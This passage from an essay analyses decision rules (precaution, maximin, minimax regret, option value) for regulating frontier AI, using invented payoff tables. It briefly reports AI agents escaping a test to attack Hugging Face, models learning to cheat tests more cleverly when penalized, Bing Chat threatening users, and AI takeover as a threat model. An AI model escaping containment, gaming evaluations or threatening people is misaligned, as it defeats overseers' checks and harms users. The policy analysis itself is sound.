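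Sunstein does not say which protective measure he has in mind, and his argument supports each under different conditions. Licensing fits it best if the tests are good, because it preserves most of the gains and uses the waiting period to gather evidence. A cap fits if it keeps development below the level at which catastrophe becomes possible, or slows it enough for researchers to recognize the danger in time. A cap that does neither leaves the worst case unchanged, which is essentially Miotti's objection to caps. If nobody can yet tell a safe system from a dangerous one, a regulator applying the tests honestly would approve nothing above the dangerous level, and the argument supports a pause. It supports a temporary pause more readily than a permanent one, because a temporary pause gives up less. But when the pause ends, Proceed's worst case is the same as before, unless people have used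 the time to learn which state they are in or how to make the dangerous one safe.

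## Precaution triggered by a possible catastrophe

Maximin applies to every choice, whether the worst case is extinction or a small loss of money. Catastrophe-triggered precaution applies only when an activity plausibly threatens catastrophe. A government then restricts the activity without waiting for a reliable estimate of the probability. The rule comes from the precautionary principle, which has more than 20 definitions, ranging from some that demand very little to others that would stop almost anything.

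### Weak and strong versions

According to Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s, when planners were dealing with acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Its best-known wording comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak version of the principle rules out one reason for delay but does not settle who has the burden of proof.

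Much then depends on what "cost-effective" means. Kaivanto takes it to mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. On the invented payoffs, License passes that test against Proceed only if the probability of Dangerous is above 40 percent, so the test again depends on the disputed probability. The word can also mean that a measure gives up the least for a given amount of protection. License gives up 20 points in Safe to gain 30 in Dangerous, while Pause gives up 60 to gain 40, so License gains more per point given up, whatever the probability of Dangerous. But this comparison is useful only once someone has decided that the protection is worth having.

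The 1998 Wingspread Statement, signed by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, sets out a strong version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It doesn't mention costs, and it covers minor harms as well as irreversible ones. Licensing frontier AI would likewise place the burden of proof on the developer.

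The Wingspread signatories did not specify how much proof is enough. In 2002 the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder set a standard by calling for a risky activity to be prevented until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto calls this standard super-strong and points out that it exceeds the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which corresponds to a probability above 99 percent but below 100. No developer could meet Blackwelder's standard for a frontier model, so requiring it for a license would amount to a permanent pause.

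In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, urged policymakers to reject precaution for AI in favor of an "innovation principle", under which speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. This principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, as Narayanan and Kapoor also do.

### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

Sunstein criticized the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) for forbidding the steps it requires, since precautions have dangers of their own. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defended a version limited to catastrophes. He argued that when an activity's worst case is catastrophic, regulators should take special measures against it even if they can't reliably judge its probability.

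Sunstein gave three reasons for precaution against possible catastrophes. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an improbable catastrophe. (A one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone alive is an expected loss of more than 800,000 lives.) Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits come much later. Third, regulators sometimes face Knightian uncertainty, in which they cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. The first two reasons call only for correcting mistakes about expected value. Only the third requires a different decision rule, and there Sunstein drew on maximin while still asking regulators to consider what the precautions cost.

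A rule of this kind has three settings that maximin lacks. The trigger is the kind of harm that activates the rule. The plausibility threshold is how credible a scenario must be to count. The rule of proportion determines how much precaution follows.

In the variant where Proceed's worst case is 39, maximin picked Pause. Precaution against catastrophe doesn't apply there, because 39 is only a setback, so a government would choose by its ordinary methods. With the original entry of 0, the trigger is met, and if Dangerous is plausible enough, the government must restrict development. The choice of restriction depends on the rule of proportion. If the rule calls for the least costly measure that prevents catastrophe, the government chooses License. If it calls for the measure with the best worst case, the government chooses Pause and is following maximin again.

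### How plausible is plausible enough

If the threshold is too low, any imaginable disaster justifies a ban. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic was meant to prevent this. *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger raises the reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet.

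The same thing happens in the running example if people may enter any loss. If Proceed yields −V in Dangerous, License overtakes it once the probability of Dangerous exceeds 20/(50 + V). If V is a trillion, that probability is about one in 50 billion. A plausibility threshold blocks the mugger's argument because a scenario must be credible before anyone considers the size of the loss.

A threshold expressed as a probability revives the dispute it was supposed to avoid. If the trigger were a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would say that it had been met, and the skeptics, at 0.12 percent, would say that it had not. At 0.1 percent, both groups would say that it had. This is an advantage over expected value, because people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 can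 still agree on whether a threshold has been crossed. But Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a forecaster's record can hardly reveal exaggeration of probabilities as low as 0.1 percent. Their forecaster G, who never goes below 1 percent, would put every danger above that threshold, however unlikely it was.

Officials could instead ask for evidence of a mechanism, such as a causal story in which people have already observed each step in some weaker form. Christiano offers something like this for an AI takeover. In his account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. A skeptic will answer that these two missing elements are what would make it a catastrophe. Laboratories can at least investigate this dispute by testing whether models acquire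 either one.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a state is possible with a number between 0 and 1, called its degree of membership. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so a person can raise one state's membership without lowering another's. For example, a takeover by AI might have a membership of 0.3, and ordinary technical progress a membership of 1.

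Dominitz and Manski find that maximin often breaks conditions any reasonable rule should meet when each payoff is multiplied by the membership of its state. In the running table, for example, if Safe has membership 1 and Dangerous has membership m, the lowest weighted payoff is 0 for Proceed, 30m for License and 40m for Pause. Maximin therefore chooses Pause for any m above zero, however small. When m is zero, all three options tie at zero, so a state that the chooser considers impossible still determines the result. The weighted forms of expected value and of minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible regret, avoid these faults.

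Someone still has to choose the membership numbers, and Dominitz and Manski say that this choice is subjective, so a government would argue about membership instead of probability. Their paper is more helpful on unforeseen disasters. They add a leftover state for everything unforeseen, and suggest that a decision maker set limits on how good or bad outcomes in that state could be instead of guessing its probability.

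### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto addresses proportion by comparing two mistakes regulators can make: blocking a harmless technology and allowing a dangerous one. The scheme divides the expected loss from wrongly blocking by the expected loss from wrongly allowing. A small ratio gives a red light, meaning that regulators should intervene now, and a large ratio gives a green light. In the amber zone between them, regulators wait and monitor.

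On the invented payoffs, wrongly pausing costs 60 points in Safe and wrongly proceeding costs 40 in Dangerous. With p as the probability of Dangerous, the ratio is:

60(1 − p) / 40p

The ratio is 13.5 at p = 0.1, 1.5 at p = 0.5, and about 0.17 at p = 0.9. The boundaries between the zones depend on how well current science can tell a dangerous system from a safe one, and on how much surprise regulators will tolerate. If the science can't tell them apart at all, the amber zone disappears and the light changes from green to red at a ratio of 1. In the example, this happens at p = 0.6, above which Pause has a higher expected value than Proceed.

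The amber zone covers cases where evidence might still change the decision. The scheme comes from signal detection theory, in which regulators should block a technology when a test result is sufficiently more probable in Dangerous than in Safe. If the required ratio is 13.5, the result must be at least 13.5 times as probable in Dangerous. If the strongest result any test could produce were only five times as probable in one state as in the other, no result could change the decision when p is below about 23 percent or above about 88 percent, and amber would cover the range between. If the strongest result were 20 times as probable, amber would run from about 7 to 97 percent. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent gives a green light with the weaker tests and an amber one with the better tests. Better tests therefore make monitoring worthwhile for people who would otherwise have gone ahead.

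The costs in the ratio also depend on the intervention. For License against Proceed, the ratio is 20(1 − p)/30p, which falls below 1 when p exceeds 0.4. Kaivanto regards this dependence as an advantage because it forces people to name the precaution they want, and cost-benefit analysis can then compare the candidates.

The scheme needs the probability p to compute the ratio, so it doesn't help when that probability is unknown. It also requires people to accept trade-offs. Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, or the freedom to innovate as something that can never be traded away, will accept no ratio, so Kaivanto excludes such strong versions of both principles. The scheme runs into trouble too if the public stops believing the scientists, because each group then falls back on its own view of the costs, and society splits into people who see only red and people who see only green.

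Regulatory sandboxes, which are trials limited in time and in the number of people affected, can keep a technology in the amber zone. The limited scale reduces the harm if allowing the technology was a mistake, and the trial provides evidence of how much harm it would do at full scale. For frontier AI, this works only while the system stays inside the trial, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

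### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Waiting before making an irreversible decision can be valuable in itself. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that a developer could build on now or later. Building can't be undone, so waiting preserves the choice. If people will know more later, preserving that choice has a value, which economists call option value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Sunstein's 2006 article turned this idea into a second principle, for irreversible harms, under which regulators pay something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

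In the running example, suppose that a temporary halt loses 10 points in Safe and that by its end people know which state they are in. They then go ahead if they are in Safe, for 90 points, and stay paused in Dangerous, for 40. The halt has an expected value of 90(1 − p) + 40p, which beats Proceed once p exceeds 20 percent, whereas a permanent pause beats Proceed only above 60 percent. The halt's threshold is lower only because people learn which state they are in. At p = 30 percent, halting beats proceeding at once only if the chance of learning this is above about 58 percent.

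Two economic models differ on whether society learns about a technology's danger during a halt. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some of its uses are hard to undo. Society learns as time passes, because a dangerous technology might have revealed itself by then, so each year in which no danger is revealed makes danger less likely. If a dangerous technology had a 50 percent chance of revealing itself each year, an initial 20 percent probability that the technology is dangerous would fall to about 11 percent after one such year and 6 percent after two. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption,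 because a disaster would do more damage.

Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the result depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real use, faster adoption reveals harms sooner and lets people respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if the technology can be withdrawn afterward.

Both models can be right about different harms. Discrimination by a hiring program will show up in use, and the owner can then switch the program off, as Gans assumes. For catastrophe as defined here, the most important evidence would arrive with the harm, when it would be too late to withdraw the system. Years without disaster are also less reassuring for frontier AI than Acemoglu and Lensman's arithmetic suggests, because they count as evidence only if a disaster could have happened during them. If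 the danger begins at a capability that no system has yet reached, those years provide almost no evidence about it.

Gans's argument still applies, but only to lesser incidents. Researchers learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face that they would not have learned if nobody had built the agents. This supports continuing to study systems at the present level, but it gives no reason to build the next level before people have understood those lessons.

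### Whether a pause can be undone

The option-value argument for a halt assumes that people can restart AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 10, 2026), Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, thinks they almost certainly would, and that the risk of an extremely long halt is low. She compares people who fear one to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will not forget about it. She also thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little.

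On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) took the opposite view on November 30 in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy argues that AI is driven by Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and by growth in investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Lost momentum will be difficult to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding dries up and progress stalls. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

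The argument about investment supports a long delay better than a permanent one. Investors who have lost money on half-built data centers may well stay away for years. But wolajacy accepts that Moore's law would continue as part of the general progress of civilization, and cheaper chips would make it easier to try again. Grace gives a reason why people would want to restart but does not say how long it would take them.

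The running example shows how much this matters. If a halt costs d points in Safe, and people learn the truth during it, it beats Proceed when p exceeds d/(40 + d):

| Result of the halt, if the state is Safe | Cost d | Halt beats Proceed when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Development restarts promptly | 10 | 20% |
| One chance in ten that it never restarts | 15 | 27% |
| A long AI winter | 40 | 50% |
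| Development never restarts | 60 | 60% |

A small chance that a halt becomes permanent only slightly raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it. If a halt would probably lead to an AI winter, that threshold rises a good deal, and on these payoffs someone who accepts Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate of catastrophe should oppose the halt.

The design of a pause can lower d. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops its frontier training runs on its own terms and resumes if others don't join in. Its capability researchers move to products or to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The company therefore keeps its staff and may keep much of its income, which partly answers the worry about momentum. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants AI research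 and development to stop as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both plans specify in advance what would end the pause, so restarting only requires carrying out a decision already made. But they also make it more likely that the pause ends before anyone has learned what they needed to know.

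The ability to stop later may not last either. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters more. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if companies built very powerful AI and then tried to hold it back for safety, there was a good chance that the systems or the techniques behind them would leak or be stolen. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If Christiano is right, a government that goes ahead now and waits for clearer signs of danger may lose the option of pausing effectively.

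### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may be too late to reduce the harm, especially if capabilities advance suddenly. The report describes a partial solution that combines early-warning systems, which trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, with rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

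Many people have resolved the dilemma by waiting for more evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt policies that require major commitments.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. An absence of past disasters can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth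 in 1986, and those successes had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The industry also pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. *A Path* has 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not list. Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled.

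The comparison with tobacco shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but it is a weaker guide to AI catastrophe. When the tobacco companies were stalling, doctors already had many smokers' deaths to study, so delay meant ignoring existing evidence. With AI, much of the disputed evidence does not exist yet, and an honest official may want to see it before stopping a whole industry.

Casper and colleagues draw a modest proposal from this analogy, one that holds up even though the analogy is weak. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about the risks of AI is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because such regulation produces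 the missing evidence. They list 15 process regulation objectives and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to do more.

Winter and Bullock recommend similar measures but are more optimistic, assuming that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh the risks. They reject the precautionary principle because it could drive development to countries with less oversight and offers little guidance on what to regulate. Their proposal, which they call radical optionality, consists of reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government capacity to test models, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and better security for the models. Bullock (2026) describes this as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if very advanced systems arrive. Winter and Bullock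 say the burden on companies would be negligible and the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers.

Winter and Bullock's policy applies option value to the government instead of the technology, and it is hard to oppose because its burdens are negligible. But their argument would justify much more. They write that if transformative AI may arrive soon, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally will be worthwhile. By that reasoning, a license that improved the odds a good deal would be worth a heavy burden too. Their case for stopping at measures with negligible burdens depends on their assumption that the benefits will probably prevail, which people worried about catastrophe don't share.

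In the table, a government that only builds capacity gets the same payoffs as under Proceed, including the 0 in Dangerous. It does better only if officials recognize the danger and use their powers in time.

### When the checks miss the danger

Any rule that lets development continue until something goes wrong depends on a warning that comes before the harm. In the running table, License represents such a rule, and when the checks miss the danger it scores 0, like Proceed, while Pause still scores 40. Let m be the share of dangerous cases that the checks miss. The expected value of License is then:

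80(1 − p) + 30p(1 − m)

License overtakes Proceed when p exceeds 20/(50 − 30m), and Pause overtakes License when p exceeds 40/(50 + 30m). As the checks get worse, the range in which License is the best choice shrinks from both ends:

| Share of dangers missed | Proceed is best below | License is best between | Pause is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% and 80% | 80% |
| A quarter | 47% | 47% and 70% | 70% |
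| Half | 57% | 57% and 62% | 62% |
| More than five-ninths | 60% | never | 60% |

Once the checks miss more than five-ninths of the dangers (about 56 percent), License is never the best option, and the choice is between Proceed and Pause. Worse checks raise the value of p needed to leave Proceed and lower the value needed to adopt Pause. If the checks go from perfect to missing a quarter of the dangers, a person who puts p at 45 percent should switch from License to Proceed, and a person who puts it at 75 percent should switch from License to Pause.

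There are reasons to think that m is high at present. Christiano told Patel that current methods of risk assessment are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. The way companies train models can also make tests less reliable. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, a model penalized for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Such a model may then pass a test because it has become better at passing tests. Still, the checks catch some things. Investigators discovered the attack on Hugging Face and reconstructed much of what the agents had done, though the damage had already begun by the time they found it. The delay was tolerable because the damage was small.

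The value of m also affects how to read Amodei's position. In the essay that Lifland quotes, he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and says he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This trigger requires evidence of danger before development stops. It protects people only if that evidence reaches and convinces Anthropic before an unstoppable system is running. Other companies' thresholds and some laws have the same weakness. Requiring positive evidence of safety before each step reduces the risk from missed warnings, because a lack of warnings from tests doesn't count as permission to proceed. However, tests could still wrongly indicate that a system is safe.

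## Minimax regret: limiting the largest loss from choosing wrongly

Maximin ignores one of the two mistakes that Kaivanto's scheme compares, halting a harmless system, because that mistake never produces the worst outcome. Minimax regret counts both mistakes by calculating each option's regret in every state, meaning its shortfall from the best option in that state. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

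### The rule on the running table

In the notation that Dominitz and Manski also use for maximin, Savage's rule chooses the option c that solves:

min over c in C of [ max over s in S of ( max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ]

The innermost term finds the best payoff available in state s, and subtracting w(c, s) gives the regret of option c there. In the running example the best payoff is 100 in Safe and 40 in Dangerous, so the regrets are:

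| | Regret in Safe | Regret in Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| License | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Pause | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret picks License, whereas maximin picks Pause. In the variant where Proceed yields 39 in Dangerous, maximin still picks Pause, but minimax regret picks Proceed because Proceed's largest regret is 1 and Pause's is 60.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the general reason for preferring regret. If every option does badly in some disaster and the options hardly differ there, the maximin choice still depends entirely on that disaster. Regret measures only how much the options differ within each state, so losses that are the same whatever the government chooses cancel out. Suppose a pandemic in the Safe state cut every payoff there by 90 points. Maximin would switch from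 Pause to Proceed, although the pandemic has nothing to do with AI policy, while minimax regret would still pick License.

Anderson and Zachary also compared maximin and minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Maximin led to an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret to 0.329. The lowest possible average for someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely is 0.325. But because the scenarios were equally likely, the test favors rules that treat them evenly, as minimax regret sometimes does.

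### A hidden probability of one half

If License is unavailable, the largest regrets are still 40 for Proceed and 60 for Pause, so the rule picks Proceed. Expected value also favors Proceed when Safe and Dangerous are equally probable, since Proceed then averages 50 and Pause 40. The two methods always agree when there are two options and two equally probable states.

Suppose option A beats option B by a points in one state, and B beats A by b points in the other. A's largest regret is then b and B's is a, so minimax regret picks A when a is greater than b. Maximizing expected value with a probability of one half on each state gives the same choice, because A's expected value exceeds B's by (a − b)/2. If instead one option is at least as good in both states and better in one, both methods choose it.

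An official who says nobody knows the odds and uses minimax regret to choose between proceeding and pausing therefore makes the same choice as someone who thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance. Few of the surveyed forecasters would accept that figure, and the official has no more evidence for it than for any other.

Minimax regret and equal weighting can disagree once there are more states. Suppose someone divides Dangerous into two states with the same payoffs, one where an AI escapes control slowly and one where it escapes quickly. The regrets don't change, so minimax regret still picks Proceed over Pause. Equal weights of one third now favor Pause, with an average of 40 against about 33 for Proceed. This is a point in favor of minimax regret, because describing a danger in more detail should not change a policy. With more options as well, the minimax-regret choice may not be the best by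 expected value under any set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios.

### How bad catastrophe is

If catastrophe scores −1,000 instead of 0, the rule picks Pause over Proceed when those are the only two options, because Proceed's regret in Dangerous rises to 1,040 while Pause's largest regret stays at 60. The switch happens once catastrophe scores below −20. At exactly −20, catastrophe is as far below a pause as unrestricted development in Safe is above one, 60 points in each case. Most people who think extinction is possible would say it is much further below a paused world than a prosperous world is above it.

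If catastrophe is valued at −1,000, Pause has a higher expected value than Proceed only when the probability of Dangerous exceeds 60/1,100, or about 5.5 percent. Someone who accepts Hinton's 10 to 20 percent should therefore pause, while a skeptic who puts it at 0.12 percent should proceed. Minimax regret gives them both the same answer because it doesn't use their probabilities. The answer depends instead on how catastrophe is valued, so people who once argued about the odds will argue about whether catastrophe scores −10 or −1,000, or whether to include the Dangerous column at all, since Proceed has no regret without it.

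The change doesn't affect License as long as its checks work. License still yields 30 in Dangerous, so its largest regret remains 20 and it still ranks above Pause. If officials add a state in which the tests fail completely, License also yields −1,000 there, its largest regret becomes 1,040, and the rule selects Pause. Once catastrophe is bad enough, a license with imperfect tests is therefore as vulnerable under minimax regret as under maximin.

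Minimax regret can favor a partial cap over both extremes. Let t be the strictness of a cap, from 0 (Proceed) to 1 (Pause), and suppose that payoffs change linearly with t. A cap then yields 100 − 60t in Safe and 40t in Dangerous, with regrets of 60t and 40 − 40t. The largest regret is lowest at t = 0.4, where both regrets are 24, compared with 40 for Proceed and 60 for Pause. Expected value would favor one extreme or the other unless the probability of Dangerous were exactly 60 percent, and maximin would always choose a full pause. If the catastrophe payoff is −1,000, minimax regret sets t at about 0.95, which is nearly a pause.

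The compromise depends on the assumption that a partial cap brings partial protection, which Miotti denies. The choice also depends on very few scenarios. Anderson and Zachary prove that, if the costs in each scenario rise steadily on either side of their lowest point and the solution is unique, then a choice of n continuous quantities depends on at most n + 1 scenarios. Two scenarios can therefore determine how strict a single cap should be, however many a government studies. They conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

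### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

The regret of an option depends on the best alternative in each state, so adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. With the original payoffs and only Proceed and Pause available, the rule picks Proceed. Now suppose there is a third option, a crash safety program that stops frontier development and spends on safety research at an emergency pace. It is worth 20 in Safe, where most of the effort is wasted, and 90 in Dangerous, where it makes advanced AI possible without catastrophe.

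| | Regret in Safe | Regret in Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Pause | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Crash safety program | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The choice moves from Proceed to Pause, although the payoffs of both haven't changed and the government doesn't adopt the new program. This violates a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which maximin and expected value both satisfy. If License is also available, it ties with Pause at 60.

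Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitable new option. Whoever adds it doesn't need to persuade anyone that it is a good idea. The rule picks License from the three original options. A company that wants no restrictions could propose an all-out race worth 150 in Safe and −20 in Dangerous. Proceed's largest regret would then be 50, the race's 60, License's 70 and Pause's 110, so the rule would pick Proceed. A campaigner who wants a pause could propose a crash program worth 95 in Dangerous instead of 90, and the rule would pick Pause.

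Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret every year, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which electricity network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which the rule picks only Y from projects X, Y and Z, but picks both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. The sponsor of a hopeless project could therefore prevent a rival's good one from being chosen.

They also show that judging projects together can give a different answer from judging them one by one, even when their costs add up. Suppose a testing requirement costs 3 if AI is safe, going without it costs 4 if AI is dangerous, and a limit on computing power has the same costs. An agency considering either measure alone would adopt it, since its largest regret is 3 with the measure and 4 without it. An agency considering both would have a largest regret of 8 if it adopted neither, 4 if it adopted one and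 6 if it adopted both, so it would adopt only one. How a government divides the work between agencies would then determine how much it regulates.

One remedy is to measure regret against the median option in each state instead of the best one, which reduces the influence of extreme proposals. But if there are three options and none is better than another in every state, an option that is always in the middle has no regret and is chosen automatically. In the crash program example, Pause is always in the middle, so the rule would still switch from Proceed to Pause.

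### Why critics and defenders disagree about it

Critics regard the independence of irrelevant alternatives as a basic condition of rational choice. Under this condition, if Proceed is better than Pause, learning about a third option that nobody wants shouldn't reverse that ranking. Savage later proved that anyone who satisfies certain reasonable-looking conditions must choose as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. People who want a regret rule without implicit probabilities therefore have to accept that the ranking of two options can depend on which others are available.

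The critics also object that people who compare options two at a time by minimax regret can prefer y to x, z to y, and x to z. This can't happen with two states, because the rule then ranks each pair of options as expected value would if both states were equally likely. It can happen with three states, and a government that chose among x, y and z through a series of two-way votes could then end up with any of them, depending on the order of the votes.

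Defenders answer that the added option is relevant because regret measures missed opportunity. Once the crash program is available, a government that proceeds in Dangerous misses 90 points rather than 40. The economist Jörg Stoye has given eight conditions that together imply minimax regret. One is a weaker form of independence, under which adding an option cannot change the choice if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. The crash program changes the choice only because it beats every other option in Dangerous.

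In a solo paper, Manski goes further and questions why consistency between different lists of options should matter at all. People have to choose sensibly from the list they actually face, and what they would have chosen from another list is hypothetical. On this view, any rule that avoids dominated options is rational, and expected utility has no special status.

His argument is convincing for a doctor choosing between two approved drugs, because nobody can add a third to influence her. But when a government decides on frontier AI, companies, campaigners and officials propose the options, and each has a preferred result. The government could protect itself by admitting only options it could carry out, and by checking whether its choice stays the same when it removes each of the others in turn. License passes this second check in the running table, since it still has the smallest maximum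 regret if either Proceed or Pause is removed. But the crash program might also be a realistic option, and if it is included, License only ties with Pause.

### Regret as an argument for racing

Minimax regret can also support arguments against caution. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, uses it to argue that no rational country would join a global pause. The post takes the danger from superintelligence seriously but argues that nobody can calculate the probabilities on which a pause depends. A companion essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that the chance of a bridge collapsing and someone's 15 percent estimate of AI doom are structurally different kinds of probability.

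The post describes a country choosing between honoring a pause and secretly breaking it. The country cannot rule out that a rival is cheating, or that the cheating will succeed. If it pauses and the rival reaches superintelligence first, it is permanently subordinated and loses an astronomically large prize. If it cheats and gets caught, it suffers sanctions or military strikes, which are painful but limited. The maximum regret from pausing is therefore far larger than the maximum regret from cheating, so a country following minimax regret would race.

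Three assumptions carry the argument:

- The first country to reach superintelligence gets something good.
- The penalty for being caught is finite and much smaller than the prize.
- Nobody can reliably detect cheating before it succeeds.

The post defends the third at length, claiming that covert work looks just like ordinary software or safety research until it crosses the decisive threshold. If inspectors could always expose a cheating rival in time, the rival's victory would no longer be a possible state and only the penalty for cheating would remain, so minimax regret would favor pausing.

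In a footnote, the author admits that the second assumption is open to dispute if being caught leads to a nuclear war.

A commenter disputed the first assumption, arguing that the AIs may be the winners, with humanity extinct or permanently powerless, so a country that races recklessly would lose along with everyone else. Some invented numbers show how this changes the calculation. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, subordination −200, the penalty −100, and a continued pause 0. Let D be the loss if a racing country loses control of its own system.

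| | Racing would win the prize | Racing would be caught | Racing would lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,000 | −100 | −D |
| Pause | −200 | 0 | 0 |

The post considers only the first two columns, where Race has a largest regret of 100 and Pause one of 1,200. With the third column included, Race's largest regret is D whenever D exceeds 100, and minimax regret favors Pause once D exceeds 1,200. The third column assumes that the rival would have kept to the pause. If the rival would have raced and lost control anyway, both options end in the same catastrophe, so both have zero regret.

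The author replied that if winning may bring devastation, the prize is really a lottery. But valuing that lottery requires the probability that the winner loses control, and the author says nobody can know numbers of that kind. Without that probability, minimax regret compares the worst mistake on each side, so the choice depends on whether extinction is worse than the prize is good. Someone who takes extinction seriously can hardly assume otherwise.

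The commenter also argued that the danger falls over time as people learn to manage it, so a pause makes it more likely that anyone wins at all. That would raise the value of Pause in the table. The author doubts that anyone could tell whether alignment research was making progress, and expects a pause to give people more time to disagree about it. The author also worries that a pause leaves the field to the most reckless countries. That is a reason to fear unilateral restraint, but it also weakens the claim that the first to reach superintelligence would win a prize, since a reckless developer is the most likely to lose control.

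The post also overstates its result by calling a pause a "robustly dominated strategy". A dominated strategy is never the better choice, but the post gives cheating a positive regret when the cheater is caught, so pausing is better in that case. The calculation shows at most that cheating has a smaller maximum regret than pausing, and that conclusion depends on the options listed. The post ends by tentatively suggesting joint development, in which the US would open up to Chinese firms and both countries would approach superintelligence together, but it leaves this option out of the regret calculation. If joint development were worth more than 450 in each of the first two columns, its maximum regret would be smaller than that of racing.

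### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

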